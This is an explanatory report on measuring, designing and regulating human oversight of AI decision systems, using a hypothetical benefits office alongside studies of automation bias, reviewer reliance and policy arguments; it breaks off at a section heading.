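# Measuring, designing and regulating human oversight of AI systems

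## What human oversight of AI is and what makes it good

Human oversight of AI is the work of people whom an organisation assigns to monitor an AI system and intervene where necessary to reduce harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, points to decades of earlier work on aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, where people had to watch machines that mostly ran themselves. Laws and company policies now call for similar oversight of AI. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires it for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A law can require an organisation to assign someone to oversee a system, but it can't ensure that the person will notice problems.

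In a hypothetical public office that pays benefits, software reads each claim and recommends granting or refusing it, and a caseworker confirms or overrides the recommendation. A wrong refusal may leave a family short of rent. A wrong grant costs public money and may later leave the claimant in debt. Australia and Poland have both run similar welfare systems, in which staff nominally checked the output. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), includes both cases.

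Monitoring, in this office, means comparing what the software recommends with what the claim file contains, such as payslips and a rental contract. Gaube and colleagues describe it more generally as observing a system's behaviour and outputs against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Intervention means acting on a risk found through that comparison. The caseworker may override the refusal, pass the file to a specialist or ask for the software to be halted. Oversight in their sense is also deliberate, meaning that somebody holds the role and is trained for it. A colleague who notices an odd refusal by chance helps the claimant, but the office can't count on that happening again.

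### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe such arrangements by where the person stands relative to a "loop". The word comes from control engineering, where a sensor repeatedly reads a machine's state and an actuator corrects it. *Humanwashing* (2026) reproduces an early diagram in which a human operator is part of that loop. The phrase "human in the loop" has since taken on other meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) finds that it combines three lineages, each with a very different role for the person: the aviation user who must prevent unintended harm, the person who authorises a weapon's action, and the worker whose feedback trains a machine-learning model.

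With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves, so at the benefits office no letter goes out until the caseworker approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it, so letters go out every evening unless the caseworker withdraws them before then. With a human out of the loop, letters go out without a caseworker seeing them, although someone may have given the system its instructions beforehand. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) suggests that approval suits separate decisions with plenty of time between them, which describes benefit claims fairly well but not emergency braking.

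Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that approving a decision differs in kind from vetoing one, although the two are only one step apart on a well-known scale of automation levels. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; at level 6, it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. The difference matters when the human doesn't act. If a caseworker who must approve each claim falls ill for a week, claims pile up and somebody notices, whereas if she only has a veto, every claim goes through unread and perhaps nobody does.

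Baum and Laux also argue that oversight proper is always an on-the-loop role, though not everyone will accept this. They reason that someone who must act for the process to run is part of the process, while an overseer stands outside it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of interface design, takes the same view and does not count routine approval as oversight. The caseworker can still be an overseer, because Baum and Laux let one person hold both roles. Each claim needs her approval, and she also oversees the system if she has the preparation and the position to notice bad recommendations and stop them. Most offices won't care how her role is classified, but they can learn from the argument that her click shows she handled a claim and is no evidence that she checked it.

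### The work and the watching

Gaube and colleagues separate the work from its supervision. The task layer includes the job (deciding claims), the AI system, the people who use it, and the organisation around them, with its deadlines and procedures. The oversight layer includes the people who watch the task layer, any tools they use, such as dashboards or automatic warnings, and the rules they follow. Overseers repeatedly monitor, assess the risk against the goals of oversight, decide, and intervene, though they may legitimately decide to do nothing.

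One overseer is rarely enough, so the framework divides the oversight layer into at least three types. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when the caseworker overrides one refusal. Systemic oversight deals with patterns, as when an analyst sees that refusals of self-employed claimants have doubled in two months and has the developers correct the software. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations, as when an officer finds that refusal letters omit legally required reasons and orders a change.

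The distinction is useful because some errors don't show up in individual cases. A caseworker who handles forty files a week cannot see that refusals for one group have risen across the country, and each refusal may look defensible when she reads it. The analyst can see the rise, but by then the letters have gone out. Baum and Laux offer a useful test, which is whether someone can still step in before a decision takes effect, however much time has passed. If the office holds its decisions until Friday and someone reviews the batch on Thursday, the reviewer can still help the claimants in that batch, whereas a review the following month can only help later claimants.

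One person may fill several of these roles. The caseworker belongs to the task layer because she decides claims, and to the real-time oversight layer because she is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Combining the roles saves money and is often unavoidable, but it means she is checking a process that she is under pressure to keep moving. Baum and Laux propose adding someone structurally independent at the systemic or compliance level, who doesn't share that pressure. But adding overseers can make it less clear who is responsible. Gaube and colleagues found this risk with two formally designated overseers when they tried their framework's documentation template on a hiring process.

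### What the overseer is there to achieve

The same framework names three aims, each more demanding than the one before.

Handover, the least of them, means that a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. For example, a caseworker decides a claim by hand when the server is down or when the claimant is a seasonal worker with income in two countries. She needs to know enough about the case to pick it up halfway. She also needs to be alerted that she should take over, and the EDPS warns against assuming that this will happen. A system may register high uncertainty and still have no mechanism for passing the case on. The briefing's example is a welfare system, which should alert an operator when income records conflict with the declared income or when a claimant's hardship is undocumented.

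Error detection is harder because nothing has visibly broken. The software returns a refusal with no sign of uncertainty, and the caseworker has to notice that it is wrong. According to Gaube and colleagues, success depends on how detectable the error is, how able the overseer is to identify it, and whether the available intervention works.

Synergy, where person and machine together do better than either would alone, is the hardest goal to achieve. It requires appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. The overseer has to consider her own mistakes as well as the machine's, because she introduces a new error whenever she overturns a sound recommendation.

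### Four conditions, and how a caseworker can lack them

Oversight can fail even when an office has assigned it to someone. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines an overseer as effective if and only if they have four things: causal power (some available action would avert the risk), self-control (they can actually perform that action), epistemic access (they know about the risk and the remedy) and fitting intentions (they want to act). The paper derives these conditions from what a person needs to avert a risk reliably.

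Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Watching the system isn't enough, nor is having what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work. The caseworker lacks causal power if her override changes a field on the screen but the payment system still uses the software's original answer. Her manager may also keep her from overriding the software. Poland's employment services used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and client advisors had formal authority to change the result. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher up.

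Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what they would lead to. The caseworker lacks it if her screen shows a refusal and a risk score but no payslips, or if nobody has taught her how the rules treat irregular earnings.

This problem can be worse with systems that write a fluent analysis where older ones gave a score. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that to find an error in such a text, a reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out herself, so the system saves her no work. This seems too strong as a general claim. If the software writes three pages on a claimant's circumstances, a caseworker can check a stated income against a payslip much faster than she could write the three pages. But the argument holds for omissions.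 She can't tell that the summary left out a disability certificate unless she reads the file, which is the work the software was supposed to spare her.

Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean that the overseer can choose a course of action and follow through with it. Both exhaustion and boredom undermine it. They give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. Reviewing benefit claims can be just as dull. If the caseworker has confirmed two hundred sound recommendations over the past five weeks, she may confirm the next one without really checking it, even though she never decided to stop checking.

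Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to rely on the absence of an alert, despite available evidence to the contrary. The caseworker shows this bias when she confirms a refusal even though a payslip in the file contradicts it, or when she doesn't open a file because the software didn't flag it.

The remaining condition is fitting intentions, which means the overseer has to want to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues mention an overseer who uses the position to discriminate, but ordinary incentives can also undermine oversight, less visibly. Under Robodebt, which Australia ran from 2016 to 2019, an automated comparison of income records produced debt notices to welfare recipients, and staff were formally responsible for reviewing them. In theory, staff had the power and the understanding to override the system. According to the EDPS, many processed the notices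 without proper review, under internal policies and performance targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. Similarly, if the caseworker must file a report every time she overrides a decision but never when she confirms one, she has a reason to let a doubtful refusal pass.

Sterz and colleagues observe that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so an overseer is effective when she has moral responsibility and fitting intentions. An office that hides payslips from its caseworker therefore blames the wrong party if it holds her responsible for a wrongful refusal. Gaube and colleagues note that overseers do become scapegoats in this way for the failures of designers or organisations.

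The four conditions are useful for diagnosing problems with oversight but much less useful for measuring how effective it is. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge is "sufficient", because overseeing a factory robot requires different knowledge from overseeing an admissions tool. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. An office could therefore argue in good faith that its caseworkers meet all four conditions and still not know how many wrong refusals they fail to catch.

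### Meaningful, effective, good

Rules and guidelines call for oversight that is "meaningful" or "effective", often both. Sterz and colleagues treat the words as synonyms, but the EDPS distinguishes them. Meaningful oversight is active involvement by someone with the power and position to monitor the system in substance, rather than as a formality or symbolic gesture. Effective oversight has a tangible positive impact on outcomes, above all by preventing or mitigating harm. The two overlap, because the EDPS also expects meaningful involvement to improve the quality of decisions. Still, oversight can be meaningful without helping the people affected very much. A caseworker might read every claimant's file with care and have full authority to override the software, yet miss nearly all its errors because they concern exactly the things that the file doesn't show.

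From here on, oversight counts as good to the extent that it reduces harm compared with the same system without it. This definition follows Gaube and colleagues, who judge effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It also matches a measure proposed in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, which compares the system's performance with and without oversight. In the benefits office, the comparison is with a system whose recommendations all take effect without anyone reading them.

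Suppose, for illustration, that the software gets 60 of 1,000 claims wrong and that a caseworker without it would get 50 wrong. Three reviewers each fix 30 of the software's errors, but they overturn different numbers of its correct recommendations.

| Arrangement | Errors caught | Sound recommendations overturned | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | – | – | 60 |
| Caseworker alone | – | – | 50 |
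| Reviewer A | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Reviewer B | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| Reviewer C | 30 | 40 | 70 |

Reviewer A achieves synergy. Reviewer B passes the standard, since 55 is better than 60, but on accuracy alone the office would do better without the software. Reviewer C catches half of all the errors but leaves claimants worse off than they would be with no reviewer. The table also counts every wrong decision as equally bad. A comparison has to weight errors by the harm they cause, since a family that loses its rent money surely suffers more than a treasury that overpays by the same sum.

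Holding the system fixed can also make oversight look better than it is. The EDPS worries that organisations lean on human review as a safety net and put less effort into testing the system. If the office buys worse software because a caseworker will be there to catch the mistakes, a comparison with that same software will overstate her benefit because it leaves out the harm done by the purchase.

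Some reasons for wanting a person involved have little to do with error rates. In the same seminar report, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg lists accountability and human autonomy as aims of oversight alongside risk reduction, and she includes human examination of contested decisions. The EDPS asks for clear ways to appeal, explanations that let people challenge a decision, and automation that respects human dignity. Suppose the software correctly refuses a claim, and a caseworker then meets the claimant, hears her out, explains the rule and changes nothing. The meeting may well not reduce harm, but the claimant may feel, with some justification, that the office owed it to her. An office can keep a caseworker for that reason, but the reason is separate from safety and needs its own defence.

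## How well people catch AI errors

Hundreds of experiments have compared people who get an AI system's advice with people who work alone. Fewer have also measured how the system performs without anyone checking it, which makes them useful for judging oversight. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 such experiments, reported in papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems covered, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

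### Two ways of scoring a pair

Vaccaro and colleagues compared human-AI pairs with the human alone and with the stronger of the two alone. They used Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the spread of individual scores, so that different tasks can be compared on one scale. Pairs scored 0.64 higher than the human alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 74% of unassisted people. But pairs scored lower than the stronger of the two alone, with a difference of −0.23 (interval −0.39 to −0.07). AI advice therefore helped people, but an organisation would on average have scored higher by using only the stronger performer.

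The results behind that average differed depending on whether the human or the AI was better alone. When the human was better, the pair outperformed both, beating the human by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54, at least on the scores the researchers chose to measure. The second result is a problem for human oversight, which this report counts as good only if it reduces harm compared with leaving the same system unsupervised.

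One of the pooled experiments shows both outcomes, using the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When it was classifying photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

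Whether a caseworker improves on the software by overriding it depends on how accurate each of them is. Suppose she would get 50 of 1,000 claims wrong by herself, the software gets 60 wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 104 claims, and she will be right on 57 of those. Now suppose the supplier improves the software so that it gets only 10 wrong. They will disagree on about 59 claims, and she will be right on 9 or 10. Her judgement is as good as before, but if she overrides the software every time they disagree, she will now reverse about five correct recommendations for every error she fixes. To help, she has to know when to override it, which takes more than being good at deciding claims.

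Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative systems, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by an effect size of 0.53. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a score for the AI alone, and on those the human-AI pair trailed the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.35. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the extracted numbers may well be wrong. Still, the two analyses agree, even though they share almost no studies.

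*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial with 50 physicians in which access to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, brought almost no benefit, even though the model did better alone. Physicians with access to the model had a median diagnostic score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources.

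### Professionals facing wrong advice

These scores mix cases where the system was right with cases where it was wrong. To see how well people catch errors, one has to look at the second kind separately. Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists, each of whom read 50 mammograms with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

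| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced readers misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. The table doesn't show how they would have done without a suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that comparison for a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, who were significantly less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice.

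Wrong advice from language models seems to mislead people too. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, whose suggestions were sound for one group and contained deliberately planted serious errors for the other. About 70% consulted it, and the group with flawed advice reasoned significantly worse. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, but it clearly didn't protect them fully.

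*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that physicians who received a biased answer from a model often left their own answer unchanged or made it worse. Showing them the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect. The confidence interval on the odds ratio runs from about 6 to nearly 5,900, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is very uncertain.

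*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether education experts respond differently to a wrong mark when they believe an AI gave it. They all saw identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark, which was either too harsh or too lenient and was labelled as coming from a human or an AI. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers took part, and they were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark when they believed an AI had given it. In a school, such a mark is roughly comparable to a wrongful refusal of benefits.

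### When the reviewer brings a bias too

Reviewers can also add errors of their own. Green and Chen (2019) found early evidence of this in *Disparate Interactions*, a study in which people used the same kind of risk score differently depending on a criminal defendant's race. The participants were lay people recruited online, so the study left open whether professionals would do better.

A later study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a summing task or played a trust game, and the professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.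 One group decided without AI. Another saw grades from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "fair" model that left both out.

The researchers told the professionals which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They still followed the generic model as readily as others followed the fair one. Professionals who worked without a model slightly favoured women over men. This gap disappeared among those using the fair model, while those using the generic model, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against women. The generic model also biased choices against Italians. The professionals' own preferences for a gender or nationality influenced their choices just as much with either model as without one.

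The professionals gave surprisingly little weight to any advice. Even when a model rated one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following the model every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the behavior to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and reject automation bias as the explanation. This seems right for how often people complied, but women still lost out, because a discriminatory system can bias reviewers even when they ignore most of its recommendations.

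### Why errors get through

The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine against the available evidence, and the mammogram results fit it well. The bias may work partly by reducing the effort people put into checking. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports that people in an online fact-checking experiment put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. If the software marks a refusal as 98% certain, a caseworker might skim the file, find nothing wrong in the part she read, and confirm the refusal without feeling that she had deferred to the software, because she had looked at the file.

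In the same experiment, however, people on the whole gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated the precision of their own judgement. The same person can trust an AI too much in one case and too little in another. She may accept a confident error, then overturn a sound recommendation because she has a feeling about the claimant. Telling staff to be more sceptical may therefore lead them to accept fewer errors but reject more sound recommendations.

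Warnings have some effect. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of warned participants later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't warned. But warned participants with AI support still made more errors than people who did the task without AI. The participants who accepted the AI's biased advice most freely also tended to find it most helpful, so reviewers' satisfaction with an AI system isn't good evidence that they are overseeing it well.

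Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. If the software gets 6% of claims wrong, a caseworker who handles forty claims a week meets two or three errors a week. If it gets 0.6% wrong, she meets about one a month. People are bad at watching for something that rarely happens, and Gaube and colleagues list prolonged passive monitoring among the tasks for which humans are poorly suited. They also cite *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance* (Rieger and colleagues, 2025). As the software improves, the caseworker gets less practice at finding errors and has more reason to expect none.

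Research on older automation found a related pattern called the "lumberjack effect" (the higher the tree, the harder it falls). A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, summarised in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, showed that as automation takes over more of a task, workload drops and routine performance improves, but people lose track of what is going on and do worse when the automation fails and they have to take over. An office that measures only routine performance would therefore conclude that more automation is better.

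Careful review doesn't help if the reviewer has nothing independent to compare the output with. Suppose the software refuses a claim based on a two-year-old tax record of the claimant's income, and the caseworker's screen shows the same record. However carefully she checks the refusal, she will agree with it. The earlier arithmetic assumed that her mistakes and the software's were unrelated, which is false when both rely on the same bad source. A payslip or a phone call to the employer would give her some independent evidence, but getting it takes time. *Cognitive reshaping* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

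Time pressure can make people check AI outputs less carefully. If a proper check takes 30 minutes and a caseworker has 12 minutes per claim, she has time to check only two claims in five properly. If she must sign every one, she will probably check them all badly. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs. The experiments above aren't good evidence of how much damage time pressure does, since none was designed to measure it. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out right. Without that feedback, a caseworker can't tell that her quick checks are missing errors, so she has no reason to slow down.

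### From the experiment to the office

The percentages above don't show how many errors a real caseworker would miss. In the mammogram study, 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong, far more than most organisations would tolerate. Frequent errors should make reviewers more suspicious, so a real radiologist using a more accurate system might catch a smaller share of its errors. But a real radiologist might also do better, because the researchers had primed their readers to trust the system, and a radiologist at work might have earlier scans, a colleague to consult and the risk of being sued.

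Medical experiments also tend to use written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of diagnostic support from language models used fixed texts or structured tasks, so participants did not have to gather information from a patient while forming a view. A caseworker who can question the claimant can catch errors in a way those physicians could not, though her backlog may leave little time for it.

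Vaccaro and colleagues warn that researchers may have studied arrangements unlike those used in practice. In most of the decision tasks they reviewed, the human and the AI each made the whole decision, and only three of the 106 experiments assigned them separate parts in advance. Those three showed a gain, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The 2026 analysis found better results where the human and the AI divided the work, but it presents this as a lead for further experiments. Much of the disappointing record may come from organising the work poorly.

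Oversight does sometimes work. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, mentions child welfare experts who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice. It also describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. The child welfare experts may have done better because they know things about families that a score doesn't contain. The causes of missed errors in these experiments turn up in many settings, so an office can reasonably assume they apply to its own work, but it will have to measure its own error rates.

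### Can a requirement for oversight do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that such policies assume people can catch an algorithm's errors, which the evidence doesn't support. He says the requirement still reassures people, so an agency can adopt a system it could not have defended on its merits. When the system harms someone, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who signed off.

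If the benefits office tested its software and found that it wrongly refused 8% of disabled claimants, nobody would let it run alone. But if a caseworker confirmed each refusal, the minister could tell parliament that a human being takes every decision, and the purchase would go ahead. If a claimant then lost her home two years later, the file would name the caseworker as the person who confirmed the refusal. On Green's account, the caseworker's presence makes things worse, because the office would otherwise have had to fix the software or do without it.

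In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable, but observes that democracies have always depended on fallible officials and have coped by building distrust into their institutions. Oversight of AI could work the same way, with rules that allow for the overseer's failures. At the benefits office, caseworkers might have to give written reasons for confirming a refusal as well as for overriding one, and an outside body might recheck a sample of their decisions. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards to reflect the research on automation bias and to hold both the provider and the deployer of a system accountable, which would make it harder to put all the blame on the caseworker.

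The evidence supports Green's premise better than his most general conclusion. Professionals followed a discriminatory model despite an explicit warning about it, and physicians who had just taken a course on AI were misled by planted errors. But he would be wrong to infer that people can't oversee algorithms at all, because human-AI pairs outperformed both the human and the AI alone when the human was the better of the two. None of these experiments tests his claim that a nominal check legitimizes a bad system, which is about how agencies behave.

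Laux's reply is also hard to test, because nearly all these experiments study individuals at a screen. They show that an unsupported reviewer is unreliable, which he already grants, but they can't show whether second reviewers or outside audits would fix the problem. The Joint Research Centre's study offers a hint, since removing gender and nationality from the model reduced gender bias, while warning people about the model that used them did not stop it. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on that experiment, also recommends monitoring the outcomes of decisions and giving reviewers data on their own performance and biases. These proposals are sensible, but the experiment didn't test them.

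Green, like Laux, places the responsibility on institutions. An agency should have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that its planned oversight is effective, and the public should be able to review both before the system goes live. Green and Laux differ mainly in how much weight to give a human reviewer before that evidence exists. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act, argues that organisations should use human overseers only where they have proven effective at preventing harm in the given case. This is a good rule as long as the office also applies it to the software. Removing an unproven reviewer and letting the software's recommendations take effect unread would save a salary without making claimants any safer.

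## Choosing indicators of oversight quality

An office has to decide what to measure before it can show that its reviewers prevent harm. An oversight indicator is a measurement used as evidence of how well oversight works. In the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, a working group on evaluation proposes many indicators, including documentation, costs, the reviewers' motivation and the time they take to resolve a problem.

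The office can choose indicators more easily if it sorts them into four groups: outcomes (what happened to claimants), behaviour (what reviewers did), the overseer's state (her workload, awareness and trust) and conditions (whether she had the means to do the job). Outcomes are the most convincing evidence, but they can take months to collect. The office can check conditions before it processes any claims, although good conditions don't guarantee good reviews.

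### Outcomes

The simplest outcome indicator is the number of wrong decisions that get past the reviewer. The office can estimate this by having an experienced colleague decide a random sample of finished claims again, with better evidence than the reviewer had and without seeing her decisions. If the office also logged the software's recommendations, it can use the same sample to count how many of the software's errors she caught and how many correct recommendations she overturned. Once the office has decided how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful grant, it can estimate how much harm she prevented.

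Such samples are often too small. If 3% of decisions are wrong after review, a sample of 200 will contain six wrong decisions on average, but it could easily contain two or eleven by chance, so the office couldn't tell whether its reviewers had improved since the last quarter. The count also depends on the software. If the supplier halves the software's errors, about half as many will get through, even if the reviewers catch the same share as before.

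Successful appeals are much easier to count, and someone other than the reviewer decides them. But the count depends heavily on who appeals. Suppose reviewers let 300 wrongful refusals through in a year, and one in ten of those claimants appeals and wins. The office counts 30 successful appeals. If it then rewrites its letters in plain language and twice as many people appeal, it will count 60, though its reviewers are no worse. The count also misses claimants who are too ill to appeal, and hardly anyone appeals against a payment they shouldn't have received. Appeals are therefore useful for learning what kinds of error get through, but their number is a poor guide to the total.

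### Behaviour

Most offices will start by measuring reviewers' behaviour, because their case-management software already records it. The override rate is the share of the system's outputs that reviewers reject or change. If it stays at zero over thousands of claims, either the system is nearly perfect or nobody is checking its outputs. Other values are hard to interpret, because two reviewers with the same rate can differ in sensitivity (how well they tell wrong outputs from sound ones) and in criterion (how much evidence of error they require before rejecting an output).

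Review time is more informative when it is very short. A caseworker who confirms a refusal 20 seconds after opening a 40-page file can't have read it. If the file stays open for half an hour, she may have studied it or she may have been on the phone. Logging which documents she opened helps a little, since a caseworker who never opened the applicant's payslips didn't check them.

Escalations are cases that a reviewer passes to a specialist or a manager. A fall in their number may mean that cases got easier, or that the specialist's queue got so long that reviewers stopped adding to it. The log looks the same either way, so someone has to ask the reviewers why the number fell.

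Detection delay is the time between a system doing something harmful and the people responsible discovering it. It matters most for systems that act without waiting for approval, as AI agents often do. However, it covers only the harm that somebody has found. Suppose an office discovers three faults in its software after 5, 10 and 15 days, an average of 10. Then a new analyst finds a fault that has been wrongly cutting payments for 400 days. The average rises to about 108 days even though oversight has improved, while an office that never looks for old faults will have a much lower average.

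### Following the software when it is right

None of these logs shows whether the reviewer was right to follow the software or to depart from it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures that do. A person first decides a case alone, then sees the AI's advice and decides again. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, counting only those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer, counting only those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

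Suppose a caseworker and the software disagree on 60 claims:

| Her first judgement | Software | Claims | She ends up right | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 30 (she switches) | Relative AI reliance: 30/40 = 0.75 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 (she holds firm) | Relative self-reliance: 8/20 = 0.40 |

She ends up wrong on 22 of the 60 claims, having rejected good advice on 10 and accepted bad advice on 12. Alone she would have been wrong on 40, so the software helped her a great deal. But the software alone would have been wrong on only 20, so her review slightly increased the number of errors. With the same relative AI reliance, she would reduce errors only by holding firm on more than 10 of the 20 claims where the software was wrong, a relative self-reliance above 0.5. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the pair outperforms both the person and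 the AI alone, and this pair does not outperform the AI.

Simpler measures would not reveal the problem. One is the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. The caseworker switched on 42 of 60 claims, or 70%. A colleague who switched on all 40 claims where the software was right, and on only 2 of the 20 where it was wrong, would also score 70%, but she would make 2 errors compared with the caseworker's 22.

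When the answer is an amount, researchers often use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer toward the AI's. If the caseworker first puts a claimant's monthly income at €1,000, the software estimates €1,400 and she settles on €1,300, she has moved three quarters of the way to the software's figure, so the weight is 0.75. This measure also doesn't show whether she was right to move.

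Merging the two reliance measures into one score can also hide a failure. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people did not override wrong advice more often, and that is the result that matters to an office worried about wrongful refusals. They overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be chance.

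The two measures can move in opposite directions. In an experiment reported in *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, 126 people classified images. Explanations shown alongside confidence scores made them better at resisting wrong advice but worse at accepting right advice.

Both measures require the person to record a judgement before seeing the AI's output. This is routine in experiments. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them had people decide first. In an office, this step uses up the time the software was supposed to save, so a manager might ask a caseworker to do it on only one claim in twenty. Even then, committing to an answer first may make her more careful than usual, in which case the sample would overstate the quality of her everyday work. There is also no good benchmark for her score,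 because 20 of the 22 studies tested lay people.

A more serious limitation is that neither measure counts cases in which the person's first judgement matches the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that when the two agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply thought the same. Excluding these cases is reasonable in research on reliance, but in oversight it leaves out the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. If the caseworker and the software both work from the same outdated tax record, she could score a perfect 1.0 on both measures and still let through every refusal based on that record. Raees and Papangelis note that an older scoring method counts such shared errors as over-reliance, so studies can report different results for the same behaviour.

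*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) objects to judging reliance by how each case turned out. It argues that the usual definition lacks statistical grounding and can lead to contradictions, and it separates how often people follow the AI from how well they can tell cases apart with the information they have. Suppose a caseworker leans slightly towards granting a claim, sees that software with a 94% success rate would refuse it, and switches. She has acted sensibly, but relative self-reliance counts the switch against her if the refusal proves wrong. Schemmer and colleagues partly accept this, saying that random errors, which have no pattern a person could detect, will keep scores below 1. A low score may therefore mean that the caseworker needs better evidence rather than more training.

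### The overseer's state

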